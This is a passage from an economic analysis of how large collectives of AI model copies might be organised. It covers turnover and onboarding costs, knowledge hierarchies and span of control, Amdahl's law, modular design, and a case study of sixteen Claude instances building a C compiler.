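| Adaptation (training courses, lower output at first) | €9,445 | €3,780 |
| Disruption (time colleagues spend helping) | €3,513 | €5,044 |
| Total | €15,843 | €9,969 |

The totals come to about three months' wages in Switzerland and almost four in Germany. Much of this is output lost while new workers learn the job. Suppose a new worker produces 60% as much as an experienced one in the first month, then 70%, 80% and 90% in the next three. Over the four months, the firm loses output worth one month's wages.

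Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018), in *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, broke down the costs in a similar way for Switzerland. The average cost was 16 weeks' wages. Search made up only 21% of that, low initial productivity and formal training 53%, and informal instruction by colleagues 26%.

*Employee Replacement Costs* (Dube, Freeman and Reich, 2010) reports lower costs from a survey of Californian employers. Replacing a worker cost about $4,000 on average, or 9% of a year's wages, and about $7,000 for professionals and managers, who took 2.6 months to become fully productive. The survey asked employers for one overall figure, while the Swiss and German surveys asked about each component, which may explain part of the difference.

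Vandenberghe (2025), in *Productivity Labour Adjustment Costs*, found no productivity shortfall among new hires in Belgian firms, but a significant one among workers about to leave. However, the method assumes that one group of workers doesn't affect another's output, so it can't measure the time colleagues lose to training new hires.

Each hire also tends to cost more when a firm hires more people. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found average costs of 10 to 17 weeks' wages in Switzerland, but up to 24 weeks' wages for an additional hire when a firm was already hiring many people. According to Muehlemann's *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, 1% more hires raises a firm's total hiring costs by 1.3%. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a firm hiring ten times as many people would pay about twice as much per hire.

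### What a firm loses when someone leaves

Hiring surveys leave out much of the knowledge a firm loses when an experienced worker leaves. Comparing firms with high and low turnover doesn't reliably measure that loss either, because low productivity may itself cause workers to leave, as the economist Yu notes. Several researchers have therefore studied workers' sudden deaths.

Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. In the year after the death, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6%, and they became more likely to stay. A firm that could easily hire a substitute would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more. Using a model of how firms set wages, Jäger and Heining estimated that replacing the worker cost about two years' salary, or about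 one year's if some of the extra earnings came from longer hours. Survey estimates are typically about one month's pay.

The effects of losing a colleague can last for many years. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, found that eight years after an inventor's early death, co-inventors earned 4% less and their citation-weighted patents were down 15%. Close-knit teams accounted for the effect, which came largely from losing the experience the inventors had gained by working together. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that losing an employee who had joined in a startup's first year reduced its revenue and employment for at least ten years. Losing someone who joined later had only a small, temporary effect.

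The possible saving depends heavily on which estimate is right. Vandenberghe puts annual turnover in the US and Europe at roughly 10–20% of staff. If each replacement costs between a quarter and a third of a year's salary, as Aepli and colleagues found, turnover costs a firm about 2.5–7% of its payroll. If each costs two years' salary, turnover costs 20–40% of payroll. The two-year estimate comes from firms with fewer than 30 employees, where one person's death may do more harm than an ordinary departure from a large firm.

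### What changes when the worker is a copy

| Cost | What happens when a developer copies an instance |
|---|---|
| Search | The developer needs more chips, but no new candidate |
| Selection | One set of tests measures the skills of every copy |
| Training | The developer pays once for all copies |
| Months below full productivity | The copy has its general skills at once, but may still have to read about the project |
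| Colleagues' time | The copy needs no help with anything in its context, but somebody has to record the rest |
| Knowledge lost on leaving | Nothing is lost if the developer saves the instance's context |

A developer can evaluate a model once and then copy it, but any fault it overlooks will be in every copy, whereas a firm that misjudges a candidate gets only one unsuitable employee. Suddenly running ten times as many instances may also drive up the price of chips, even though it doesn't require competing for skilled people.

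Copying saves the most on training. A firm's thousandth engineer needs as many years of education as its first, while a developer can train a model once and then run many copies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls this "train once, deploy many". Developers often train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, but each copy needs only a few dozen to run.

To see how the cost per copy falls, assume that training costs $1 billion and that the model stays in use for a year. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.58 as the cost of an example one-hour coding session with its model Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, running one copy for 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, costs $1,160.

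| Copies | Training cost per copy | Running cost per copy | Total per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,160 | $1,001,160 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,160 | $2,160 |

Training accounts for almost all the cost of a thousand copies, but with a million, more than half the money goes on running them. However many copies are added, the total cost per copy can't fall below $1,160. The published price probably covers some of Anthropic's training costs and profit, so the example overstates the cost of running a copy. But a copy that wrote more per hour than the one in Anthropic's example would cost more to run.

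### Does doubling the chips more than double the output?

Epoch AI argues that AI has increasing returns to scale, because extra chips can both run more copies and train a better model. Let T be the compute used for training and I the compute used for inference, meaning running the model. Epoch AI makes two assumptions:

- For a given model, doubling I doubles output.
- If a developer divides T by some factor x, multiplying I by x^c keeps output the same, where c is a constant.

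Together these imply that

output ∝ I × T^c.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

The formula also shows why a bigger collective justifies a better model. If c is 1, a fixed amount of compute produces the most when half goes to training and half to running copies. A developer planning to run ten million copies would therefore do better to put more compute into training than to let the training compute per copy shrink towards zero.

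Epoch AI leaves out the effect of rising output on prices, and notes that the trade-off between training and inference often holds only over a few orders of magnitude. Every product also needs some minimum amount of compute, however good the model is. Increasing returns can therefore last for only a limited number of doublings.

For a collective working on one project, the first assumption matters most because it leaves out coordination costs. Suppose that doubling the number of copies multiplied output by only 1.4, the square root of two, while the trade-off with training stayed the same and c was 1. Doubling both kinds of compute would only double output, so there would be no increasing returns. Better training would still help, since a smaller collective could do the same work.

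### Bringing a new instance up to date

An instance can have excellent engineering skills but no information about the project it is joining. Somebody has to supply that context, including a record of what others have done. For example, the agents in an Anthropic project to build a C compiler began each session without context.

Providers charge for text by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in Anthropic's examples. Suppose a new instance needs to read two research papers, which Anthropic estimates at 125,000 tokens each, and ten long pages of documentation, estimated at 25,000 each. The total is 500,000 tokens, half of what Claude Opus 5.5 can take in at once. At $4 per million tokens, reading them costs $2. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 22 hours to read the same text.

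The hiring costs that Aepli and colleagues measured are several thousand times higher than $2, but they cover more than reading. New employees also have to learn a firm's culture and get to know their colleagues. Much of that may not be written down, so an instance that has read every document may still miss something that everybody on the project takes for granted.

An employee can also remember a document after reading it once, but an instance needs its context available at every step. If an instance sends the model 100 requests in a day and each includes all 500,000 tokens, reading them costs $200 a day.

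Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing a text, so it doesn't have to repeat the work when a later request begins with the same text. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store a text for five minutes, and $0.20 per million each time a request reuses it. The first of the 100 requests costs $2.50 and the others cost $0.10 each, for a total of $12.40, provided the stored text doesn't expire between requests. Instances can also share the stored text. If a thousand of them start within the five minutes, their first reading costs $102.40 in total, compared with $2,000 without caching.

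Even with caching, frequent fresh starts can cost more than human onboarding. If an instance starts afresh 250 days a year at $12.40 a day, its reading alone costs $3,100 a year. A German firm that pays €9,969 per hire and replaces 10–20% of its staff annually spends about €1,000–2,000 a year per job. The instance may do much more work in that time, so its reading could still cost less per unit of output.

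Shared written memory can reduce the cost further. One instance could summarise the project in 25,000 tokens, and the others could read the summary and open the original documents only when they need them. At $20 per million output tokens, writing the summary would cost $0.50. Including it in 100 requests a day, with caching, would cost about $0.62 daily, or $155 a year. But a short summary leaves things out, and an instance that doesn't know about an earlier failure may repeat it. Someone also has to keep the summary accurate as the project changes, and combining what many instances have learned is harder than passing on one instance's notes.

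### Checking the work and replacing the model

Tests on a model can show how often it makes mistakes, but not which pieces of work contain them. The cost of checking therefore rises with the amount of work, even when the cost of training is spread over many copies. In Anthropic's example session, the instance writes 15,000 tokens. Suppose a second instance reads that text along with the 500,000 tokens of project documents, which are already in the cache, and writes a 3,000-token review. The check costs $0.22, adding 38% to the session's $0.58 cost. People's work needs checking too, but a reviewer that is a copy of the author may be more likely to miss the author's mistakes because it would make the same ones.

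Copies don't resign or retire one by one, but a developer may replace all of them when it retires their model. The new model can use the old copies' written notes, but it has to process cached documents again because the cache consists of numbers that the old model computed. If a million instances share one cache and each reads 500,000 tokens from it, the reading would cost about $100,000, or ten cents per instance. Testing the new model on the collective's work and rewriting instructions that suited only the old one could well cost more. A developer can limit the disruption by running both models while it gradually moves the work across.

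Savings from the new model may soon cover the cost of switching. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. With the same number of tokens, the example session would cost about $1.96 on the older model, more than three times as much. But each replacement also has to be trained. If the $1 billion model stayed in use for only six months, training would cost a collective of a million copies $2,000 per copy per year, twice as much as before.

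## Is a hierarchy needed when expertise can be copied?

Training people is expensive, so human organisations teach their hardest skills to only a few and ration those people's time. A junior doctor, for example, treats common complaints and calls a consultant about unusual ones. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) uses this to explain why organisations have layers. In this theory, managers exist to answer questions. Because the theory doesn't depend on anyone shirking or lobbying, aligned AI instances could in principle need such managers too.

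### How a knowledge hierarchy works

A worker starts a task and runs into a problem. If she knows the solution, she finishes the task. If she doesn't, she asks a manager, who spends time on the question whether or not he can answer it. If he can, she finishes the task with his help.

Garicano showed that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Workers then learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists learn to solve the rarer or harder ones. If people can see at once which specialist a problem calls for, they can send it straight to that specialist and don't need the hierarchy.

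Let q be the share of problems that workers solve alone, and let h be the manager's time per question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a task. While n workers do one task each, they ask n(1 − q) questions, which take up h × n × (1 − q) of the manager's time. He is fully occupied when this equals 1, so his span of control is

n = 1/(h(1 − q)).

If each question takes a tenth of a task's time (h = 0.1) and workers solve 80% of problems alone (q = 0.8), one manager can support 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. The span grows quickly as workers become more capable:

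| Share solved alone | Questions per 1,000 tasks | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 95% | 50 | 200 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10,000 |

These spans are far above Graicunas's limit of five, mainly because the workers here don't interact. The formula also assumes that questions arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, a manager with no spare time builds up an ever longer queue, so the real span must be somewhat smaller.

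### Why only a few people become experts

Suppose an organisation has 51 members, and a solved task is worth 100. Knowing the common problems lets a member solve 80% of tasks and costs 10 per member per task period. Knowing the rare ones as well lets the member solve another 15% and costs a further 40. Nobody can solve the remaining 5%. The organisation can teach everyone only the common problems, teach everyone everything, or have 50 ordinary workers and one expert manager. The table shows the value left per member after learning costs.

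| Arrangement | Every member pays to learn | Learning is free | Copies share one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All know the common problems | 70.0 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| All know everything | 45.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| 50 workers, one expert manager | 82.4 | 93.1 | 92.2 |

For people, the hierarchy is clearly best, because only the manager has to learn the expensive knowledge, which he then uses on 50 workers' problems. If learning is free, the hierarchy does worse, because the manager spends his time answering questions that the workers could have answered themselves. The last column assumes that a developer trains one model and copies it, and that the ordinary workers run on an earlier stage of the same model. Learning the full set of skills still costs 50 in total, but spreading that cost over 51 copies makes the flat organisation better.

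Using data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers, Garicano and Hubbard estimated in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* that this kind of hierarchy raises the industry's production by at least 30%, compared with lawyers in the same office not dividing problems in this way. A flat collective of equally expert copies would not give up that 30%, because the gain comes from economising on expertise that people can't copy.

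### Cheaper learning and cheaper communication

Computers and telephones have made it easier both to learn things and to ask someone else. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) showed that these two changes have opposite effects on organisation and wage inequality. Workers have less reason to learn and rely more on experts when asking becomes easier, whereas they learn more and ask less when learning becomes easier.

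*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) has a simple version with one layer of workers and one of experts. The best share of problems for workers to solve alone is

x = t(k + 2w)/(2k),

where t is the expert's time per question (Garicano's h), w is the basic wage, and k reflects how much more a firm must pay for knowledge. With a basic wage of 1, the formula gives:

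| Case | t | k | Share solved alone | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | 15% | 12 |
| Cheaper questions | 0.05 | 1 | 7.5% | 22 |
| Cheaper knowledge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 22 |
| Much cheaper knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% | No experts |

Making questions easier to handle or knowledge easier to acquire raises the span to about 22 in either case. Workers know half as much as before with easier questions, but nearly four times as much with easier learning. In the last row, the firm does best by teaching its workers everything.

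The firm stops using experts once t reaches 2k/(k + 2w). This threshold falls to zero as k does, and an expert layer is then wasteful if asking takes any time at all. AI instances can also ask each other questions very quickly, which favors keeping experts. But if a million copies share a knowledge cost that would be k = 1 for a single worker, the threshold drops to about a millionth. An expert layer would then be worthwhile only if a question took less than a millionth of the time of a task, and even reading the question is likely to take longer than that.

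On this account, Patel's automated firm could give every worker an outstanding manager's expertise, so if it needed 30,000 copies of that manager, it would be for something other than answering hard questions.

### Hierarchies of humans and AI

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to this kind of model. They made these assumptions:

- People differ in knowledge, and a person solves a problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty.
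- A firm has at most two layers, and a question costs the expert the same time whether or not he can answer it.
- Firms can turn each unit of compute into an AI agent. All agents have the same fixed knowledge, which falls short of solving every problem.
- Compute is so plentiful that human time is the bottleneck, but there is still enough work to occupy every person and agent.

*Autonomous* AI can both carry out tasks and answer questions. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker did before AI, it moves people out of routine work and into solving hard problems. If it knows as much as an expert did, it moves people out of solving hard problems and into routine work. The most knowledgeable people always gain in the main version of the model, while the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

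Non-autonomous AI can only give advice. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their tasks. The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because some compute sits idle when AI can only advise.

The top layer adds value by solving problems that the layer below cannot. Suppose h = 0.1, AI agents solve 80% of problems alone, and a human expert can solve 95%. She can support 50 agents, and together they complete 47.5 tasks. Without her, the agents would complete 40, so a firm could pay her up to 7.5 tasks' worth of output. Working alone, she would complete 0.95 tasks. If the agents improve to 90%, she can support 100 of them but adds only 5 tasks. If they reach 95%, she could support 200 under the formula but would add nothing.

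A person who could solve every problem would be an exception. She would add 10 with agents at 80% (50 agents times 20%) and still 10 with agents at 99% (1,000 agents times 1%), so a small gap in knowledge can support a very large hierarchy. Her contribution, and with it the hierarchy, would disappear only when the agents could solve everything too. Ide and Talamàs exclude that case from their main analysis because the results change abruptly there.

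In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm uses AI in both layers, because the AI expert can solve only the problems that the AI worker can already solve. They mention this result in passing, but it is the most relevant one for an organisation made only of AI. If 50 agents with an 80% success rate had one task each and a copy as their manager, they would still complete only 40 tasks. If the manager did a task too, the 51 agents would complete 40.8.

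Most of their other results do not carry over. The findings on pay and occupations depend on people with different knowledge competing for jobs, which does not describe instances of one AI model. The economic model also assumes that tasks are independent and that experts only help with problems. It is a good guide to a collective answering a million unrelated customer enquiries, but not to one designing an aircraft, where a correct solution to one part may be useless if it doesn't fit the others.

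### Mixing different models

A collective can use several models. Large models usually cost more to run than small ones, which can bring back a hierarchy even if training costs nothing. Ide and Talamàs found that when several AI technologies need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the most capable. They use a weaker one alongside it only if it needs much less compute. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) gives a similar reason why human firms have managers, which is that senior judgement is scarce and expensive while junior work is cheaper.

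Suppose a large model costs $10 per task and solves 95% of tasks, including every task a small model can solve. The small model costs $1 per task and solves 80%. If the small model tries every task first and the large one starts afresh on the 20% that remain, the average cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = $3 per task, and the same number of tasks are solved. This saves money as long as the small model costs less than $8 per task.

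This assumes that the small model recognises its failures. If it is often confidently wrong, the large model may have to check everything. If each check costs 3, the average cost rises to 6, which is still below 10, but the saving is much smaller. Work can also flow the other way. At Cursor, a company that makes coding software, stronger models plan and cheaper ones carry out the plans. The planner deals with every project, unlike Garicano's manager, who sees only the exceptions.

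AI models may also differ in what they are good at. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) treats knowledge as having two dimensions, and one of two agents is stronger in each. The paper is mainly about humans and AI, but it notes that the same framework could describe two kinds of AI. In this framework, nobody can tell in advance which agent a problem suits, so one agent tries first and passes on the problems it fails to solve. The second agent is no faster, since every attempt takes the same time.

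Such a hierarchy can still help if the second agent does unusually well on the problems the first fails to solve. The invented figures below describe two pairs of models. In each pair, the first model solves 70% of problems and the second solves 60%.

| Problems solved by | Different strengths | Similar strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 55% |
| Only the first | 30% | 15% |
| Only the second | 20% | 5% |
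| Neither alone | 10% | 25% |
| Second model's success on the first's failures | 67% | 17% |

When two models have different strengths, the second solves a larger share of the problems the first failed (20 out of 30, or 67%) than of new problems (60%), so passing the failures on makes good use of its time. When their strengths are similar, the second model would do better to take new problems. If two copies can solve exactly the same problems, the second solves none of the first's failures. In practice, a second attempt by the same model sometimes succeeds by chance, but retrying does not require a manager.

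A pair may also solve problems that neither model could solve alone, if the second model can build on the first's partial answer. If that worked for six of the ten problems in the "neither" row of the first pair, the second model's success rate on referred problems would rise from 67% to 87%. Ide and Talamàs call this gain knowledge integration and think current AI systems have difficulty achieving it.

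### Experts by experience

Copies of one model accumulate different information in their contexts as they work. An instance that has spent a week on a company's payment system is the expert on it, even among instances with the same weights. In a human firm, colleagues' questions would soon fill such an expert's day, but a developer can copy the instance along with its context and have each copy answer one question. Rereading a 500,000-token context costs ten cents at the cached prices in the last section. With copying, the expert's time is no longer scarce in the way Garicano's theory requires.

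The other instances still have to find the right expert. This is easy if the question is clearly about payments, because a directory of who is working on what is enough. It is harder if customers are being charged twice and the cause could be in the payment system, the database or the login page. Each specialist may see nothing wrong in its own part. Matching problems with solvers is then difficult again, and an instance that has read a summary of every part can help by deciding where to look. In Garicano's model, a manager can solve harder problems than the workers can. This instance may know less about each part than the specialist does, but it knows how the parts are connected.

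### Deciding and checking

Some management has little to do with expertise. If one instance wants to spend the remaining test time on speed and another on security, both may be right about the facts and still need a decision. Another copy that knows no more than they do can decide, as long as both follow its ruling. A fixed rule, such as favoring the lower-numbered instance, would take less work but would ignore which choice is better.

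The time a decision-maker spends on rulings depends on how conflicts arise. Suppose each ruling takes a tenth of a task's time. If every instance causes one conflict per 1,000 tasks, one decision-maker can serve 10,000 instances. But if every pair of instances has one conflict per 1,000 tasks, the number of conflicts grows roughly with the square of the group's size, and one decision-maker can serve only about 140. The span formula gives its enormous results only when the number of questions grows no faster than the number of workers.

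*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) proposes that AI can reduce the cost of each link between a manager and a subordinate, but only down to a floor. The floor might come from uncertainty that nobody can yet resolve, differences in judgement, or the need for someone accountable. An AI collective could well still be accountable to a human owner, and better reasoning can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. The paper cites a benchmark by Pan et al. in which models chose correctly at 62.3% of decision points when the deciding evidence had already appeared, but at only 21.0% when finding out required substantial later work. The paper states that the floor is a hypothesis and that these results do not measure it.

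Adding such a floor to Garicano's formula changes it a great deal. If every worker takes up a further fraction f of the manager's time, for checking or setting priorities, the span becomes

n = 1/(h(1 − q) + f).

With h = 0.1 and f = 0.02, a manager can direct 25 workers who each solve 80% of problems alone, compared with 50 without the floor. If the workers improve to 99%, the span rises only to 48, rather than 1,000. It never exceeds 50, however capable the workers become.

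*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies research on human managers' span of control to AI agents that direct others. It argues that the best span, f, depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability matters compared with cost. Sensitive tasks may need more accurate and expensive oversight.

With a span of 50, a collective of a million workers would need 20,000 direct supervisors, 400 managers above them, eight above those and one at the top, which adds only about 2% to the number of instances. Orders would have to pass through four steps, though, and with Williamson's *a* at 0.9, only 66% of the original intention would reach the workers. For copies, this loss could therefore be a much bigger problem than the extra managers.

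Some early evidence suggests that AI organisations do add layers. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained organisations of AI agents on tasks such as making a football management game. Early in training, a chief executive agent typically hired specialists who all reported to it. Later in training, it more often hired a lead developer, who built a first version of the game for others to extend. The paper attributes this change to lower communication costs and the advantages of centralising information. Neither reason requires the lead to have rarer skills. A first version also settles many design choices before other agents can make conflicting ones. However, the agents may have partly copied the structure of human companies, and the paper cautions that the central agent can still become overloaded.

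## Which work can be divided among many instances?

The agents that will extend a product have to wait while one agent builds the first version. Adding more agents doesn't shorten the wait, so even a small amount of work that has to happen in order can limit how much a very large group speeds up a job.

### Work that has to happen in order

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, used this argument against building computers out of many processors. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, he thought, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup from parallel processing to a factor of five to seven. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves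 by nearly as much.

His paper contains no equations, but engineers now express the argument as Amdahl's law. In the version in Saylor Academy's *Parallelism and Performance*, F is the share of a job that must happen in sequence, and p workers divide the rest equally:

speed-up = 1/(F + (1 − F)/p).

Suppose a job takes one worker 1,000 days, and 10 of those days (1%) are spent on steps that must be done one after another. A million workers could do the other 990 days' work in under a minute and a half. The whole job would still take 10 days, so it would be only 100 times as fast.

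| Share done in sequence | Speed-up with 16 workers | With 1,000 workers | With 1,000,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 13.9 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.0001% | 16.0 | 999 | 500,000 |

A faster model raises the limit on speedup, but more copies do not. If each instance did every step ten times as fast as a person, a collective could do a job in which 1% of the work must be done in sequence up to 1,000 times as fast as one person.

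The limit also matters less if the job grows with the workforce, as Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out in a 2007 note printed with Amdahl's paper. If the million workers spent 10 days on the sequential steps and then 990 days on a much larger version of the rest, they would do about 990,000 times as much work as one person could in the same time. A collective that answers customers' questions can expand its job by taking on more customers, but this doesn't help a collective that has to finish one particular project before a rival does.

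### How tasks depend on each other

Amdahl's law divides a job into a sequential part and a part that workers can share freely. In practice, tasks depend on each other in more varied ways. Interdependence is the degree to which the right way to do one task depends on how others are done. The sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three patterns of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). Victor and Blackburn's *Interdependence* (1987) describes these patterns by the flow of work between units, and Kamps and Pólos's *Reducing Uncertainty* (1999) lists the coordination methods that Thompson paired with them.

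| Interdependence | Flow of work | Coordination | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | None between units | Standard rules | Instances answer separate enquiries |
| Sequential | One way | A plan or schedule | One instance translates a manual, then another lays it out |
| Reciprocal | Back and forth | Continual adjustment | One instance designs a wing while another designs its engine |

Pooled work suits a large collective best. Sequential work can also occupy many instances, but only if there are many products. If ten instances each perform a one-hour step, the first product takes ten hours, and after that the group finishes one every hour. With reciprocal work, each change to an aircraft's engine may require a change to its wing, which may then require another change to the engine.

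Thompson expected organisations to limit these costs by choosing carefully who works with whom. In his propositions, listed in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organisations first put people whose work is reciprocal into small local groups that have some freedom to act alone. They then place sequential steps next to each other, and finally group similar jobs under common rules. Physical distance matters less for instances, so a "local" group of instances might be one whose members read the same files and message each other constantly.

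Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's scale only ranks the patterns. A manager can't use it to determine whether three pooled relationships need more coordination than one reciprocal relationship, and so can't predict from it how many instances a project could use.

### Dividing a design into modules

Large projects usually mix all three patterns. The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1962 essay that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning their parts interact strongly within groups but only weakly between them. He compared such a system to a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles within them. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and only the average temperature of the other rooms affects it in the long run.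 If a project has this structure, the instances working on one part can ignore most details of the others and rely on occasional summaries.

Dividing work into parts that can be finished separately also reduces the loss from interruptions. Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever the phone rings, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one in hand. If there is a 1% chance of a call while adding each part, the second is about 2,000 times as productive. Simon calculated 4,000, an error of a factor of two that course notes from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with spotting. Similarly, when an instance's session ends halfway through a task, the next instance can use a finished module more easily than half-finished reasoning.

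Engineers can create this structure deliberately. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) describes how designers split a product into modules according to a formal plan, which allows parallel work, makes complexity manageable and leaves room for later changes. The parts of early computers depended on each other so heavily that engineers had to design every new system from scratch, according to Baldwin and Clark's account, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Computers that are more than the sum of their parts* (2000). IBM solved this problem in the early 1960s with a modular design.

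Modules need design rules, which are shared decisions such as the shape of a connector. A team that follows the rules can change the inside of its module without consulting anyone, or build several versions and keep the best. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) estimates the value of a modular system by adding up what this freedom to experiment is worth in each module and subtracting the cost of creating the architecture.

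Dividing a design into modules can make multiple attempts at it much more valuable. As an idealised example, suppose the quality of a design follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten complete designs will be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million will be 4.9 better. Now suppose the design consists of ten equally important modules whose quality varies independently. Making ten versions of every module takes about as much work as making ten complete designs, but combining the best version of each gives an average improvement of 4.9 standard deviations, the same as choosing the best of a million complete designs.

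The calculation assumes that the ten best modules fit together. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* notes that researchers had paid little attention to finding the right boundaries between modules. In its simulations, dividing a system too finely makes it unstable, while dividing it too little limits the search for designs and risks settling too early on a poor one. Correcting a mistake in the design rules is also more disruptive when there are many modules, because every team that relied on the old rule may have to redo its work.

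### When further division stops paying

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) argues that specialisation is usually limited more by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, the limit Adam Smith proposed. In the paper's model, workers start out identical and become more productive by concentrating on fewer tasks. Output per member therefore rises as the team grows, but so does the coordination cost per member. The team is at its best size when one more member would raise both by the same amount.

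A historian who studied only a few years would know those years better but would constantly have to coordinate with specialists in the years before and after. Some of the coordination costs Becker and Murphy describe come from conflicts of interest, such as shirking. Others come from failures to fit tasks together, which can also happen among workers who share a goal.

Copying an AI model could reduce both the losses from coordination and the gains from specialising. Suppose each member of a team of n produces 100 × n^0.2, minus n lost to coordination. Output per member is highest in a team of 42. If the coordination loss fell to a tenth of that, the best size would rise to about 750. But people gain from specialising largely because they have more time to learn each task, and copies of a trained model already share their skills. If this also lowered the exponent from 0.2 to 0.02, the best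 size would be only 21. Specialising would still help instances somewhat, because a large project may not fit into one context.

### Sixteen instances and a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 that went well while its tasks were separate and stalled when they weren't. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, reading about 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

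No manager instance directed the work. Each instance had its own copy of the code, and a simple loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an instance added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two instances tried to claim the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. After finishing, an instance merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim. The changes often conflicted, but the instances could reconcile them.

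Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, because the instances would solve the wrong problem if the tests were wrong. While there were hundreds of independent tests, the work was easy to divide because each instance could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each instance tried to get it to compile a different small program, such as the database SQLite.

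The instances then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. This amounted to one giant task, and having 16 instances no longer helped because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini helped the instances make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had compiled its share of the files correctly. If it failed, the instance could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. If each attempt halves the number of files that could be at fault, finding one bad file among 1,000 takes about ten attempts. Because the instances were testing different files, they could fix different bugs at the same time.

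Some files still worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another search method. A thousand files form 499,500 pairs, so checking how files interact can take far more work than checking each file on its own.

The finished compiler can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, but relies on GCC for an early step in booting one of them. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with optimisations switched off. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke existing ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks and tried hard to fix several remaining faults, but only partly succeeded.

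Carlini reported no comparison with a single instance, so we can't tell how much time parallel work saved. The project also had advantages that many projects lack. A person designed the tests and found the way around the kernel problem, and a correct compiler already existed for comparison.

### Duplicated research

The instances also tended to write code that the project already contained, so Carlini gave one of them the job of merging duplicates. Duplication can waste far more effort in research. The economist Charles Jones represented it with an exponent, λ:

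effective research effort = (number of researchers)^λ.

A million times as many researchers provide a million times as much effective effort if λ is 1, about 32,000 times as much if λ is 0.75, and only 1,000 times as much if λ is 0.5.

A shared list of claims like Carlini's can prevent some of this waste. Suppose 1,000 instances each pick one of 1,000 promising ideas at random. They would test only about 632 different ideas, because many would pick the same ones. With a list of claims, they would test all 1,000, but the list wouldn't supply new ideas for the next thousand instances.

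λ is still in dispute, partly because economists can't easily work it out from past growth when ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year and technology improves by a steady 1%, then β must be four times λ. A λ of 1 with a β of 4 fits this history as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 2. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a million-fold, technology would at first improve a million times as fast with the first pair of values and only a thousand times as fast with the second.

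Even an accurate figure for human researchers might not apply to AI copies. Researchers sometimes duplicate work because rivals keep their results secret, and a growing field may have to hire less able people. Copies working for one developer could avoid both. But copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, and Carlini's instances usually took on the "next most obvious" problem.

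### Strategic work

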